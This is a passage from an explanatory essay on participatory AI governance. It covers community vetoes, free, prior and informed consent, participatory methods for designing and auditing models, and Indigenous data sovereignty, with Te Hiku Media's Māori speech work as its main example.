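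In AI, the word "participation" can also disguise ordinary labour. Birhane and colleagues note that the team behind ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures for training and testing image-recognition models, used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check the images. These workers helped make the dataset, but presenting their work as a share in the decisions about it would be participation-washing.

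Consultation isn't participation-washing if the organisers are honest that people are only giving advice, and if that advice can still change something. *Participatory AI* cites a review by Corbett and colleagues which found that most participatory AI research informs or consults people, which is low on Arnstein's ladder, and does not share control with them. Their advice often can't change much, because most projects bring people in after the developers have settled the core of the design, according to work by Delgado and colleagues that *Participatory AI* also summarises.

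An organisation can also use a veto for participation-washing. It could give a patients' group the right to reject a finished medical model, then hand over 400 pages of test results a week before launch. The group would have no real chance to use its veto, and the developer could cite its silence as approval.

### Six features of a veto

Saying that a community "has a veto" therefore leaves most of the important details open. The six that matter most are who holds the veto, what it covers, when the holder can use it, what grounds it requires, who can override it and how long it lasts. The table compares Philadelphia's veto with one that the benefits agency from the earlier example might grant claimants over its fraud model.

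| Feature | Philadelphia, 1967–69 | Invented benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A federation of neighbourhood organisations | A council that claimants elect |
| Object | Plans on their way to the city council | Deployment of the fraud model and of each retrained version |
| Timing | Before the plan goes forward | Within 60 days of receiving test results, before launch |
| Trigger | Any difference that negotiation hasn't settled | One group's wrongful-flag rate is more than 1.5 times another's |
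| Override | In practice, the city and HUD went around it | An independent tribunal can lift the refusal after a hearing |
| Duration | Until the contract ran out | A refusal lasts a year or until the agency closes the gap; the agreement lasts five years |

A veto can apply to any stage of a system's life. Claimants with a veto over collection could stop the agency from asking for certain information. With a veto over training, they could let the agency collect the information to pay benefits but stop it from building a model with it. A veto over release would stop the agency from passing the finished model to other organisations, and a veto over deployment would stop it from using the model on claims. People have more evidence about what a system does at later stages, but by then the agency has spent its money and will be keener to go ahead.

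In the earlier example, the wrongful-flag rate in group A was about 2.25 times the rate in group B, so the claimants' council uses its right to refuse. The agency then adjusts the model until the two rates are equal. The council can no longer refuse, even though the change means more wrongful flags in group B, and even if its members think that no model should delay money for food. The wording of the trigger determines which harms are grounds for refusal, so claimants who negotiate over a trigger are negotiating over the choice of a fairness metric.

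The agency might also avoid the veto by buying a score from a contractor and calling it a case-management aid. Philadelphia's officials did something similar when they made their changes in a document that the residents' veto didn't cover. To prevent this, the agreement could apply to any tool that affects whose payment is delayed.

Someone also has to check a sample of the applications that nobody investigated to determine whether the agency has crossed the threshold. If only the agency can do this, it controls the evidence the council needs in order to refuse. The council would need access to the records and its own analyst, just as Philadelphia's residents needed their own planners.

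The council has a delaying veto, which suspends the model until a year has passed, the agency has fixed the problem or a tribunal has ruled. An absolute veto would stop the model for as long as the council wanted. The UK's House of Lords has a delaying veto over most legislation, which it can hold up for about a year but can't defeat. A delay can end a project whose funding is about to expire, but a patient developer can wait. If the agency could end the delay whenever it liked, the council would in effect have only a right to be consulted.

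Vetoes can also be formal or de facto. A formal veto is written into a law, contract or charter, so its holder can point to a rule when someone ignores it. People have a de facto veto when a project can't go ahead without them, whatever the rules say. For example, a hospital may own a diagnostic model but be unable to use it if every radiologist refuses to open it. Philadelphia's residents turned a de facto veto into a formal one in 1967, when the city needed their signatures. In 1969 they found the formal veto hard to keep without that leverage. A de facto veto can be effective, but it tends to belong to people who are already hard to replace. Benefits claimants rarely are, so they have more need of a formal veto.

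### Is free, prior and informed consent a veto?

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Several of its articles refer to "free, prior and informed consent", meaning consent that a people gives collectively, without pressure, before the decision, and with the relevant facts. Governments and Indigenous organisations have argued ever since about whether this consent includes the power to say no.

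Much of the dispute comes from the declaration's wording. Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 32 uses similar language for projects on their lands. This wording can be read as allowing a state to go ahead without agreement after seeking it in good faith. Other articles are stricter. Article 10 prohibits relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29 requires states to prevent the storage of hazardous materials on Indigenous lands without consent.

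Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the declaration, partly because they feared it would give one group a veto over national decisions. All four later endorsed it, but the US government said in 2010 that it understood the phrase to call for meaningful consultation and not necessarily for agreement. Many Indigenous advocates reply that consent means nothing if a people can't withhold it. They also object to the word "veto" because it suggests an arbitrary obstacle to other people's business, whereas they are claiming authority over their own land and affairs.

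James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued in 2009 that Article 19 doesn't give a general veto power. But he thought that the more directly a measure affects a people's life or territory, the stronger the presumption that it shouldn't go ahead without their consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had reasoned similarly in a 2007 case about the Saramaka people of Suriname, holding that the state must obtain their consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

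Anaya's reading fits the text best. The declaration contains something close to a veto over removal from land, and a weaker right over most other decisions. Even the weaker right goes beyond ordinary consultation, because a state that has already decided isn't seeking consent in good faith. The main difficulty is enforcement. The declaration isn't a treaty, so its force depends largely on national laws and courts, and it places most of its duties on states. A government's decision to use a model on Indigenous people could well be an administrative measure under Article 19. If a private company trained the model without asking anyone, Indigenous people could rely on the declaration much less.

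### A proposal for vetoes over military research

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) call on universities and research funders to create vetoes over military uses of AI research. They argue that ethics statements and impact assessments record a project's risks without giving anyone the authority to stop it. Under their proposal, a committee could block the transfer or deployment of research if it found a credible risk, such as use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Researchers could still study and publish what they liked.

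They support this with a small mathematical model. It begins with a chain of *n* organisations that share responsibility for a project, each with a probability α of coordinating with the others:

enforceability = αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

With their default values of six organisations and α = 0.95, enforceability is about 0.13. The model then asks how much restraint each organisation would choose if it lost money by holding back while its rivals didn't. Their default values give a level of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining harm, out of 100, is:

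harm = 100 × (1 − documentation × enforceability × restraint)

Even if every organisation documents its ethical review perfectly, so that documentation is 1, harm stays at about 98.

To represent a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set enforceability to 1 and replace the restraint that organisations would choose with the level the veto is supposed to enforce. If that level is 0.9, harm falls to 10. But nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that the veto works. If enforceability stayed at 0.13, harm would be about 88 even with restraint at 0.9. The model therefore can't be evidence that vetoes are effective. Philadelphia's residents had a written veto, but its enforceability turned out to be far below 1.

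In the model without a veto, few universities are likely to turn down military money, because one that does loses the funding while another takes it and does the work anyway. That is a good reason for funders to impose the same rule on every university. It also suggests that a veto at a single university would mostly move the research elsewhere.

Sahoo and colleagues also appeal to precedents, including the review boards that must approve medical research on human subjects. These boards can and do stop studies, but, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, they have no authority over how others use the results. The proposed committees would need that authority. Once researchers have published a model's code, a committee can refuse to license it for military use, but it can't recall the copies.

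The proposal is more convincing as institutional design. Its sample charter for a university covers all six features, with a 30-day limit for decisions, predefined triggers, an appeals board that can correct errors of fact or procedure, and a yearly review of every veto. The boundaries are less clear elsewhere in the paper. In one example, a committee reviews work before publication, and another suggests that facial recognition papers could have faced a "publication veto point".

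Sahoo and colleagues argue that the communities most exposed to military AI should hold the veto directly, but their sample committee gives community representatives only two of eight votes. The other six belong to three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, and one lawyer. A veto needs five votes, so the two representatives could put a project on the agenda but would need three other members to vote with them to stop it.

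## How can communities shape a model and challenge its results?

Researchers have tried participatory methods at every stage of an AI project, from defining the problem to auditing the finished system. At each stage participants produce something different, such as a diagram, a set of labels or a vote, and the developer or the organisation that runs the system usually decides whether to use it.

### Defining the problem

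Health-care organisations in the US have used an algorithm to choose which patients with complex needs should get extra care. Its developers had it predict each patient's costs, assuming that sicker people spent more. But Black Americans have long had less access to health care and so spent less on it, and the algorithm tended to pass them over however ill they were. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) think that Black patients could probably have prevented this mistake if they had helped to define the problem.

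Community-based system dynamics is a proposed method in which people draw their own account of cause and effect. A group lists things that change over time and joins them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that a rise in the first thing raises the second, and a minus sign means that a rise in the first lowers the second. The group then looks for loops. In a lending system, for instance, defaults lower a group's average credit score, so its members get fewer loans. Modellers can turn the drawing into a simulation by adding "stocks", which are quantities that build up, such as the number of borrowers, and "flows", such as new loans per year. The group can then test a change in the simulation before anyone builds it.

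Claimants at the hypothetical benefits agency might draw a loop in which a delayed payment leads to missed rent, then a move, then an address that doesn't match other records, then a higher fraud score and another delay. A data scientist with a single year's records might see only that mismatched addresses go with irregular claims, and treat the mismatches as a warning sign. The drawing gives the agency a reason to ignore mismatches that follow a delay.

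It is still a hypothesis, and someone should check how many claimants move after a delay. The agency can also ignore what participants said and build the model it had planned. Martin and colleagues cite successful uses of the method in public health and ecology but report no trial of it on a machine-learning system. Their claim about the health-care algorithm is plausible, since many Black patients could have explained why they spent less. But someone would first have had to tell them that the algorithm used cost as a proxy for need.

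### Choosing groups and metrics

People without AI training chose the groups and metrics in Luo and colleagues' credit-scoring experiment, but no lender had to act on their choices.

Some work that sounds participatory involves no affected people. *Group Fairness via Group Consensus* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cleans biased training data by looking for agreement between models. In its loan example, one model learns only from women's applications and another only from men's. If the women's model rejects a woman whom the men's model would accept, the disagreement suggests that past lenders applied a double standard, and her record becomes a candidate for deletion. The final model learns from the remaining records.

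The user picks a "debias intensity", λ, between 0 and 1. If the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes originally differ by Δ, then under certain assumptions and with enough data, a model exists for which:

remaining gap ≤ (1 − λ) × Δ

sum of the two groups' error rates ≤ λ × Δ

If the original gap is 20 percentage points and λ is 0.75, the remaining gap is at most about 5 points, and the two error rates add up to at most about 15. On four standard datasets, the method reduced unfairness more than existing techniques did, with little loss of accuracy.

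But it closes the gap in demographic parity, the metric that none of Luo's participants chose. The developer decides whether that is the right metric and how many errors to accept to close the gap, because neither can be determined from the two models.

*FairPlay* (2025) instead takes a collaborative approach to bias in datasets, seeking agreement between people. It notes that several researchers define consensus as unanimous agreement among decision-makers. Under that rule, every participant has a veto within the exercise, although the organisation that owns the dataset could still discard the result.

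People may not all agree on the questions that matter most for fairness. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports studies in Montréal in which residents rated and ranked pictures of streets. They agreed more about some visible qualities than about social ones such as inclusivity. Discussion in small groups brought them closer on some criteria but didn't remove the disagreement.

### Making the data and labels

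Feminicide is the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Many governments in the Americas record it poorly, so activists search the news for cases and keep their own counts, known as counterdata. *Human-Centered Computing and Feminicide Counterdata Science* describes interviews with 21 groups that monitor gender-based violence, and then the design of two tools with activists. One tool uses models to filter news stories, groups the stories by event and emails them to activists daily.

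Training these models meant labelling articles as relevant or not, and the labels depended on whose deaths count as feminicide. Activists might disagree about a death in police custody, for example. In the project behind *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, researchers and activists worked on the labels in several rounds, looking for cases the model handled badly and reconsidering who should be included.

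The activists also control what happens to the output. They read each story and decide whether to add it to their own database, and if the alerts aren't useful, they can stop opening them. This gives them a de facto veto, because the tool has no purpose without them. However, they are the tool's users, and the model doesn't score them or withhold anything from them.

In Mushkani's project in Montréal, 30 community organisations worked over two years to help create a dataset for a model that generates images of public spaces. They supplied 634 concepts of what makes a space good, which the project reduced to six criteria. The dataset contains 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. Each comparison has a tiny effect on the model, but dropping a concept when the criteria are chosen could remove a concern entirely. Participants who want to influence a dataset like this would probably do best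 to focus on the criteria.

### Combining people's preferences

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, is one of the most detailed attempts to build people's preferences into an algorithm. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers give it surplus food, its dispatchers choose a recipient such as a food pantry or shelter, and volunteers drive the food there. A fifth of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember the places they had used recently. 412 Food Rescue wanted an algorithm that would spread donations more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how far volunteers should drive to reach places in greater need.

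The researchers recruited 23 donors, recipient organisations' staff, volunteers and 412 Food Rescue employees, and 15 of them completed every individual session. Each person first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. From the answers, a program learned how much weight the person gave each factor, so that it could score any recipient:

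score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + … + (weight 8 × factor 8)

Participants then wrote their own scoring rules, compared them with the learned model without knowing which was which, and chose whichever represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

People's answers sometimes depended on how the researchers asked. According to Lee and colleagues, one employee's written rules favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and favoured short journeys. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more practical. The manager of one recipient organisation kept his written rules because he thought policy should come from principles, even though the learned model predicted his answers better (90% against 76%).

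When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose a shop donates a carload of bread that could go to a nearby pantry in a well-off area, a shelter slightly further away, or a distant pantry in a poor area. In this simplified example, everyone within a group agrees on the ranking.

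| Group | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) | Votes in WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Distant pantry | 46 |
| Recipient organisations | Distant pantry | Shelter | Nearby pantry | 24 |
| Volunteers | Distant pantry | Shelter | Nearby pantry | 19 |
| Donors | Nearby pantry | Distant pantry | Shelter | 11 |

If each group has one vote, the distant pantry wins with 5 points, against 4 for the nearby pantry and 3 for the shelter. With the votes that the real project used, shown in the last column, the nearby pantry wins with 114 points, against 97 for the distant pantry and 89 for the shelter, even though recipients and volunteers both ranked it last. A Borda count gives everyone some influence, but it doesn't let anyone block an option.

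The list of options also affects the result. If the shelter is closed that day and each group has one vote, the two pantries tie, so including the shelter had decided the result even though it had no chance of winning. Whoever decides which recipients are eligible therefore has some power over the outcome.

The participants set the unequal votes themselves. All but one thought that influence should depend on a group's role, and nearly all gave the most to 412 Food Rescue's staff, who know the whole operation. This was reasonable, but it gave the largest share of the votes to the organisation that already made the decisions. The people who eat the food had no votes. The researchers left them out because these people generally knew nothing about how donations reached them and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Instead, the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations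 to speak for them. All but one of the participants were white.

*WeBuildAI* compares the combined algorithm with the dispatchers' decisions on 1,760 past donations. Under the algorithm, the worse-served half of recipient organisations would have received about 20% of donations instead of 5%. Inequality would have fallen from 68 to 42 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100. The typical donation would have gone to a poorer area, and the median journey would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

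These results are good, but they come from a simulation, and choosing recipients at random did even better on equality, with an index of 32. The researchers didn't test an algorithm designed by experts for the same goals, which might have done as well. Participation mainly settled how to balance need against distance. The staff also learned from it that they had overestimated how much several volunteers cared about driving time.

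In the planned system, a dispatcher would see the twelve highest-ranked recipients and make the final choice. Most participants liked this, because a dispatcher might know things that the algorithm doesn't. But it also let 412 Food Rescue set aside the collective ranking for any donation. One employee said she might use the groups' rankings as a tiebreaker. A volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

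Field deployment was still only a plan in 2019. Later research with 412 Food Rescue examined a different part of the service, the algorithms that notify volunteers about trips. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) reports that these algorithms can leave some areas badly served, and treats the problem as mathematical optimisation. So participants could have agreed on a fair way to match food with recipients and still seen unfair results, because another algorithm decided which volunteers heard about each trip.

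### Tests that communities write

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or examples that researchers use to compare models. Communities can write benchmarks without a developer's permission. *WinoQueer* (2023) tests language models for anti-LGBTQ+ bias, using a large survey in which LGBTQ+ people described the stereotypes and harms they had experienced. The researchers turned the answers into pairs of sentences, one applying a stereotype to a queer group and the other applying it to a group that isn't queer. If a model consistently assigns a higher probability to the first sentence, it has learned the stereotype.

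The off-the-shelf models showed substantial bias. Models that write text one word at a time, as chatbots do, were more biased than models that fill in missing words, and larger models weren't significantly more or less biased than smaller ones. The researchers then trained the models further on either news about queer issues or tweets by queer people. Both datasets reduced the bias score, and the tweets generally worked better.

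The result with the tweets suggests that the way queer people write about themselves is useful training material. *WinoQueer* also treats it as evidence of the value of direct community input, but people who post on Twitter haven't agreed to help fix a language model and have no say in what it becomes. The survey respondents participated more fully, because they knowingly helped define what the test would measure. Communities that supply text can sometimes set conditions through a dataset licence.

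A benchmark changes a model only if a developer uses it. *WinoQueer* changed the models it studied, but other developers could ignore the test, or train on its sentences and improve the score while leaving other stereotypes in place. Still, a public benchmark is harder to suppress than a workshop report, because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can run it and publish the score.

### Audits after release

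An audit examines how a system behaves in use, often by giving it many inputs and studying the outputs. Users may notice problems that professional auditors miss, but they seldom have the time or technical skill to investigate them systematically. Researchers have been trying to help, for instance with *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019).

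In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked teachers in Hawai'i what auditing tools they would want. Public schools there must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and are quickly adopting generative AI. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that Hawaiians first welcomed Captain Cook, that tensions grew and that his visit ended in his death. It left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A general check for false statements might well pass this answer, since the problem is what it omits.

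The researchers held four workshops with 22 public school educators on the island of O'ahu. Participants discussed how they used generative AI and where it had misrepresented Hawaiian culture, then sketched tools that might help. They wanted to see an answer's sources, tell whether it reflected Western accounts or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag bad outputs. Where knowledge comes from is central to Hawaiian cultural practice, so the educators wanted to trace a source's genealogy as well as see the source, which ordinary software can already show.

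Zhao and colleagues conclude that a community should do the auditing, not isolated users, and that designers should first decide who ought to take part. That seems sensible for cultural questions, where a teacher new to the islands might not recognise a mistake. But their study produced only designs and did not change ChatGPT. A teacher can keep a bad answer out of her lesson, but she can't make OpenAI correct it. Overworked teachers also might not use the tools unless schools gave them time.

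The teachers could test ChatGPT themselves because anyone can type a question into it. Benefits claimants can't send test applications to a fraud model, and could commit an offence if they tried. They would depend on the agency for records, and the agency would also have to commit to acting on a review of their findings, because otherwise a community's audit would only be advisory. The agency could promise, for example, to respond to any documented disparity within 30 days and give reasons if it changed nothing.

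### Do participatory models turn out better?

*The Right to AI* (2025) calls for comparing participatory and non-participatory systems on measures such as fairness and community trust. Few studies make this comparison, and those that do often change several things at once.

In Montréal, Mushkani used the community organisations' comparisons to adjust Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. Residents at a workshop then compared the adjusted model's pictures with the original's. They preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgments and the original in 300, but were neutral in the other 1,100, more than half of the total. Mushkani argues that cities should treat the neutral answers as a sign that people haven't settled the question, rather than force them into a score.

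The original model had no extra training on public spaces. A version adjusted to the tastes of a few urban planners might also have beaten it, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of involving the community.

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) gives each stakeholder in a decision a function that scores every possible action and outcome. The system tries several compromise rules and picks the one that does best on measures the user chooses. In two case studies it outperformed models that only predict outcomes. However, the framework accepts preferences synthesised by researchers as well as those supplied by stakeholders. A system that weighs several interests should be expected to outperform one that ignores them, and it could do so without anyone consulting the people concerned.

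In a better-controlled experiment in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another, by the same method, on rules its own staff had written. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and the two did equally well at language and mathematics. This is better evidence that participation can improve a model, or at least that it needn't make one worse. But the participants were a cross-section of the public, not a community that the model had harmed, and a standard bias test can't show whether such a community would consider the model fair.

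### How much of this is still consultation?

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects and classes 39 as led by communities, 26 as co-design, and only 6 as public consultation. These counts seem at first to contradict the earlier finding by Corbett and colleagues that most participatory AI research only informs or consults people.

The two findings are compatible because the map includes a project only if documents show a way for participants to influence decisions. This rule excludes most projects that only asked for opinions, so the map can't show how common they are. The map also relies on public documents, found mainly through searches in English and German. Mushkani warns against reading it as a census.

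The map is more useful for seeing where participants have influence. A project can appear under several stages:

| Stage | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Even in projects selected because participants had influence, those participants rarely help build the model itself. This may not matter much if they have already decided the model's purpose and can reject the result. But it matters more when engineers alone then choose the proxy, the metric and the cut-off, because a model meant to find the sickest patients can end up predicting the cost of care instead.

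The individual projects vary just as much. The feminicide monitors have the strongest claim to having changed a tool in use, because they helped build it and decide what to do with its output. In the Pittsburgh and Montréal projects, participants' preferences went directly into a model, but the published results come from a simulation and a workshop. The Hawaiian workshops produced advice that the companies concerned are free to ignore. Whether participants controlled the system afterwards seems to have mattered more than what they drew, labelled or voted on.

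Universities and non-profit organisations lead many of the mapped projects. Commercial developers also involve users, but usually late and on the company's terms. Ekstrand and colleagues describe the usual process for recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping, music and video platforms. Designers try an idea on existing data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then release it to some customers to see whether they click or buy more. Users rarely help to design the system or decide what the tests should measure. When the tests measure clicks, a click on a video counts in favour of recommending similar ones, even if the user later regrets watching it.

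Anthropic's experiment went much further, since the public's rules shaped a whole model. But the company later added only one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to its own rules for its Claude 3 models, and the participants had no power to make it adopt the rest.

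## How can a community control who uses its data?

A community that holds recordings, photographs or records can set terms for their use or refuse to share them. Developers can't train a model without data, so this gives the community more power than giving opinions in a workshop, which developers can ignore. Refusing works best when the developer can't get similar material elsewhere.

### One person's data describes other people

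In most consent procedures, each person decides individually. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why this works badly. Few people read consent notices closely, and young children or people who don't know the language can't properly agree to them. Companies also find new uses, such as training a chatbot, for data they collected years ago, and by then it is no longer practical to go back and ask everyone.

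Better notices might solve some of these problems, but one person's data would still reveal things about other people. Someone who uploads her DNA to a genealogy website reveals a good deal about her siblings and cousins. Suppose a man refuses to upload his, and ten of his relatives each have an independent 10% chance of uploading theirs. The chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the database will probably include at least one of his relatives even though he refused.

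A model can also learn a pattern from people who agree to share their data and apply it to people who don't. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 migrants who claim from the invented benefits agency let it train a fraud model on their past files. The model learns that irregular claims often go with a short work history, so it gives a higher score to anyone with one, including any of the 300 who refused. One more refusal wouldn't have helped them, because the model would learn much the same pattern from 699 people's files.

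Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, sees individual data rights as limited because technology companies can draw conclusions about whole groups. A group would need collective consent to protect itself.

### Ways for a group to refuse

The simplest method is gated access, where people must apply for the data and the holder decides who gets it. Some researchers share recordings of queer people's speech this way. The holder can refuse an applicant without going to court because it can just not send a copy. Once applicants have a copy, however, they can pass it on. The holder keeps more control if it offers only an API, an interface that lets other people's software use a tool without receiving the data behind it. The holder can then cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

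A purpose-limited licence permits some uses and forbids others. It can still apply after the data has left the holder's computers, but the holder has to discover any breach and act on it.

A data trust gives control to a trustee, who has a legal duty to act in the interests of the people who supplied the data. In a data cooperative, the members pool their data and decide together who may use it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares cooperatives to credit unions. If a lender asked for claimants' pooled payment records, a trustee would have to judge whether sharing them was good for the claimants, while the members of a cooperative could vote on it. A trust is easier for people who have no time for meetings, but they have to rely on the trustee's judgment.

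*Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) points out that under EU data-protection law, people can't currently transfer some important rights to a trustee, including the right to have their data erased. Trusts and cooperatives also control only the data that people have put into them. If the lender can buy similar records from a bank, it may not care that the claimants refused.

Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland used to discuss abortion and same-sex marriage. Organisers would pick a panel at random from the people affected, adjusting it to match the wider group on traits such as gender and education. The panel would hear from the company and other interested parties, discuss the request, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. It could also rule on data that a company already has.

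Nobody has yet tried a consent assembly. Kyi and colleagues cite an encouraging experiment in which participants reached agreement in 97.5% of privacy scenarios, taking just over three minutes on average. But agreeing on privacy preferences is much easier than deciding whether a company may train a model on millions of people's data.

The decision would depend largely on who counts as affected. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, put the number of highly proficient Māori speakers at about 71,000, or 1.5% of New Zealand's population. An assembly of 100 New Zealanders deciding on the use of Māori recordings would probably include one or two of them. A panel drawn only from fluent speakers could easily reach a different decision. A company would also need some legal reason to obey either panel.

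Communities can label material that someone else already holds. Kukutai describes Traditional Knowledge labels, digital tags that show where cultural material comes from and how the community wants people to treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have applied them to wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Related Biocultural labels cover research data about plants, animals and genetic material, and three Māori tribes have added them to a national biodiversity database. Traditional Knowledge labels aren't legally enforceable, so they mainly help people who already want to comply. A program that copies only the audio of a recording would not copy its label.

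### Indigenous data sovereignty

Data sovereignty is the claim of a people or community to govern how data about it is collected, accessed and used. Indigenous peoples base this claim on their own laws and authority, so they don't have to show that a particular use would harm them. Article 31 of the UN declaration on their rights recognises their right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions. New Zealand's founding treaty, the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, upholds Māori authority over *taonga*, or treasures. The law recognises the Māori language as a taonga, and Kukutai reports that Māori increasingly see data as one too.

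The best-known international statement of these ideas is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote the principles to complement the FAIR principles of open science, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Someone could publish a well-documented collection of Māori speech online and satisfy FAIR without asking the speakers or their communities, but this would violate CARE's principle of authority to control.

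New Zealand's Māori data sovereignty principles, reproduced on the university course page *Respectful Handling of Data* (BIOSCI 738), require free, prior and informed consent for collecting and using all data from or about Māori. They also call for stronger governance where consent is less well defined. This matters for old archives, because an elder who spoke on the radio in 1992 couldn't have agreed to the recording's use in speech recognition. If she has died, her descendants may be the best people to oversee it.

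Data sovereignty also includes being able to use data. Tribes had long struggled to get official figures about their own members. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, a Māori-run data platform showed them vaccination rates by neighbourhood, so they knew where to send outreach teams.

Neither set of principles binds companies. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and Kukutai notes that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them, and that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, suggests an Indigenous data cooperative that could negotiate payment.

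### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is probably the best-known example of Indigenous data sovereignty in AI. It belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes, and started in 1990 as a radio station to help revive Māori, a language that governments had suppressed for decades. According to its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the station recorded elders who had grown up speaking the language and later digitised thousands of hours of audio. Transcribing the recordings by hand was so slow that Te Hiku decided to teach a computer to do it.

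This required many examples of speech matched with the correct text. Staff first explained the project to elders and invited them to the station to read phrases aloud. In 2018 they opened the work to everyone through a competition. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing over 300 hours of labelled speech.

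That is about seven minutes per person. Any one of them could have declined without affecting the result, but a company starting from nothing would have had to persuade thousands of people to take part. Te Hiku credits its success to the trust it had built with Māori communities.

Te Hiku collected the recordings under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku looks after the data but doesn't own it, manages it by Māori custom, and returns any benefit to the people the data came from. It doesn't release the data openly but considers each request for access.

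Anyone who wants to use its API must sign a legally binding agreement. According to Kukutai, the terms forbid surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, and building collections of Māori text or speech.

Many programmers would find this restrictive, since open-source licences let anyone use and improve a tool. Te Hiku replies that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology. If Te Hiku gave the recordings to everyone, the companies with the most computers and engineers would gain the most.

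Te Hiku turned down several companies that offered to commercialise the data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context, "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori." Te Hiku also accepts conditions on material it gets from others. When it obtained archive recordings from the public broadcaster, the terms ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed (RNZ, 2024).

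Te Hiku built a good tool despite the refusals. Duncan and colleagues, who work there, trained the first version on nearly 400 hours of speech. On their own test, the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. They keep the test private to protect the community's sovereignty, so outsiders can't check the results without their help.

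Withholding data can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Te Hiku warns that communities that withhold knowledge for fear of exploitation may stop passing it on to their own members. This is a problem for its five tribes because 84% of their members live outside the Far North. In response, Te Hiku built its own online archive, and later an app on which tribal radio stations control their own material.

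Te Hiku still uses the Kaitiakitanga licence. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Te Hiku released its speech recogniser under this licence, and that the recogniser is 92% accurate on Māori and 82% accurate on speech that mixes Māori and English.

The same article describes a synthetic voice from the University of Waikato that speaks a regional dialect. The project's supervisor, Keegan, has not released it publicly and is discussing with three iwi how they could become its guardians. A local company donated the hosting and computing power for a year, after which someone will have to pay for them.

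### What OpenAI did with Māori speech

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech in many languages and translates it into English. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in Māori. That was 0.2% of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku used for its first model.

Four of Te Hiku's staff objected in a blog post, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They mainly asked where the developers got Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something from it and release the result as open source (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI didn't respond to Context's request for comment.

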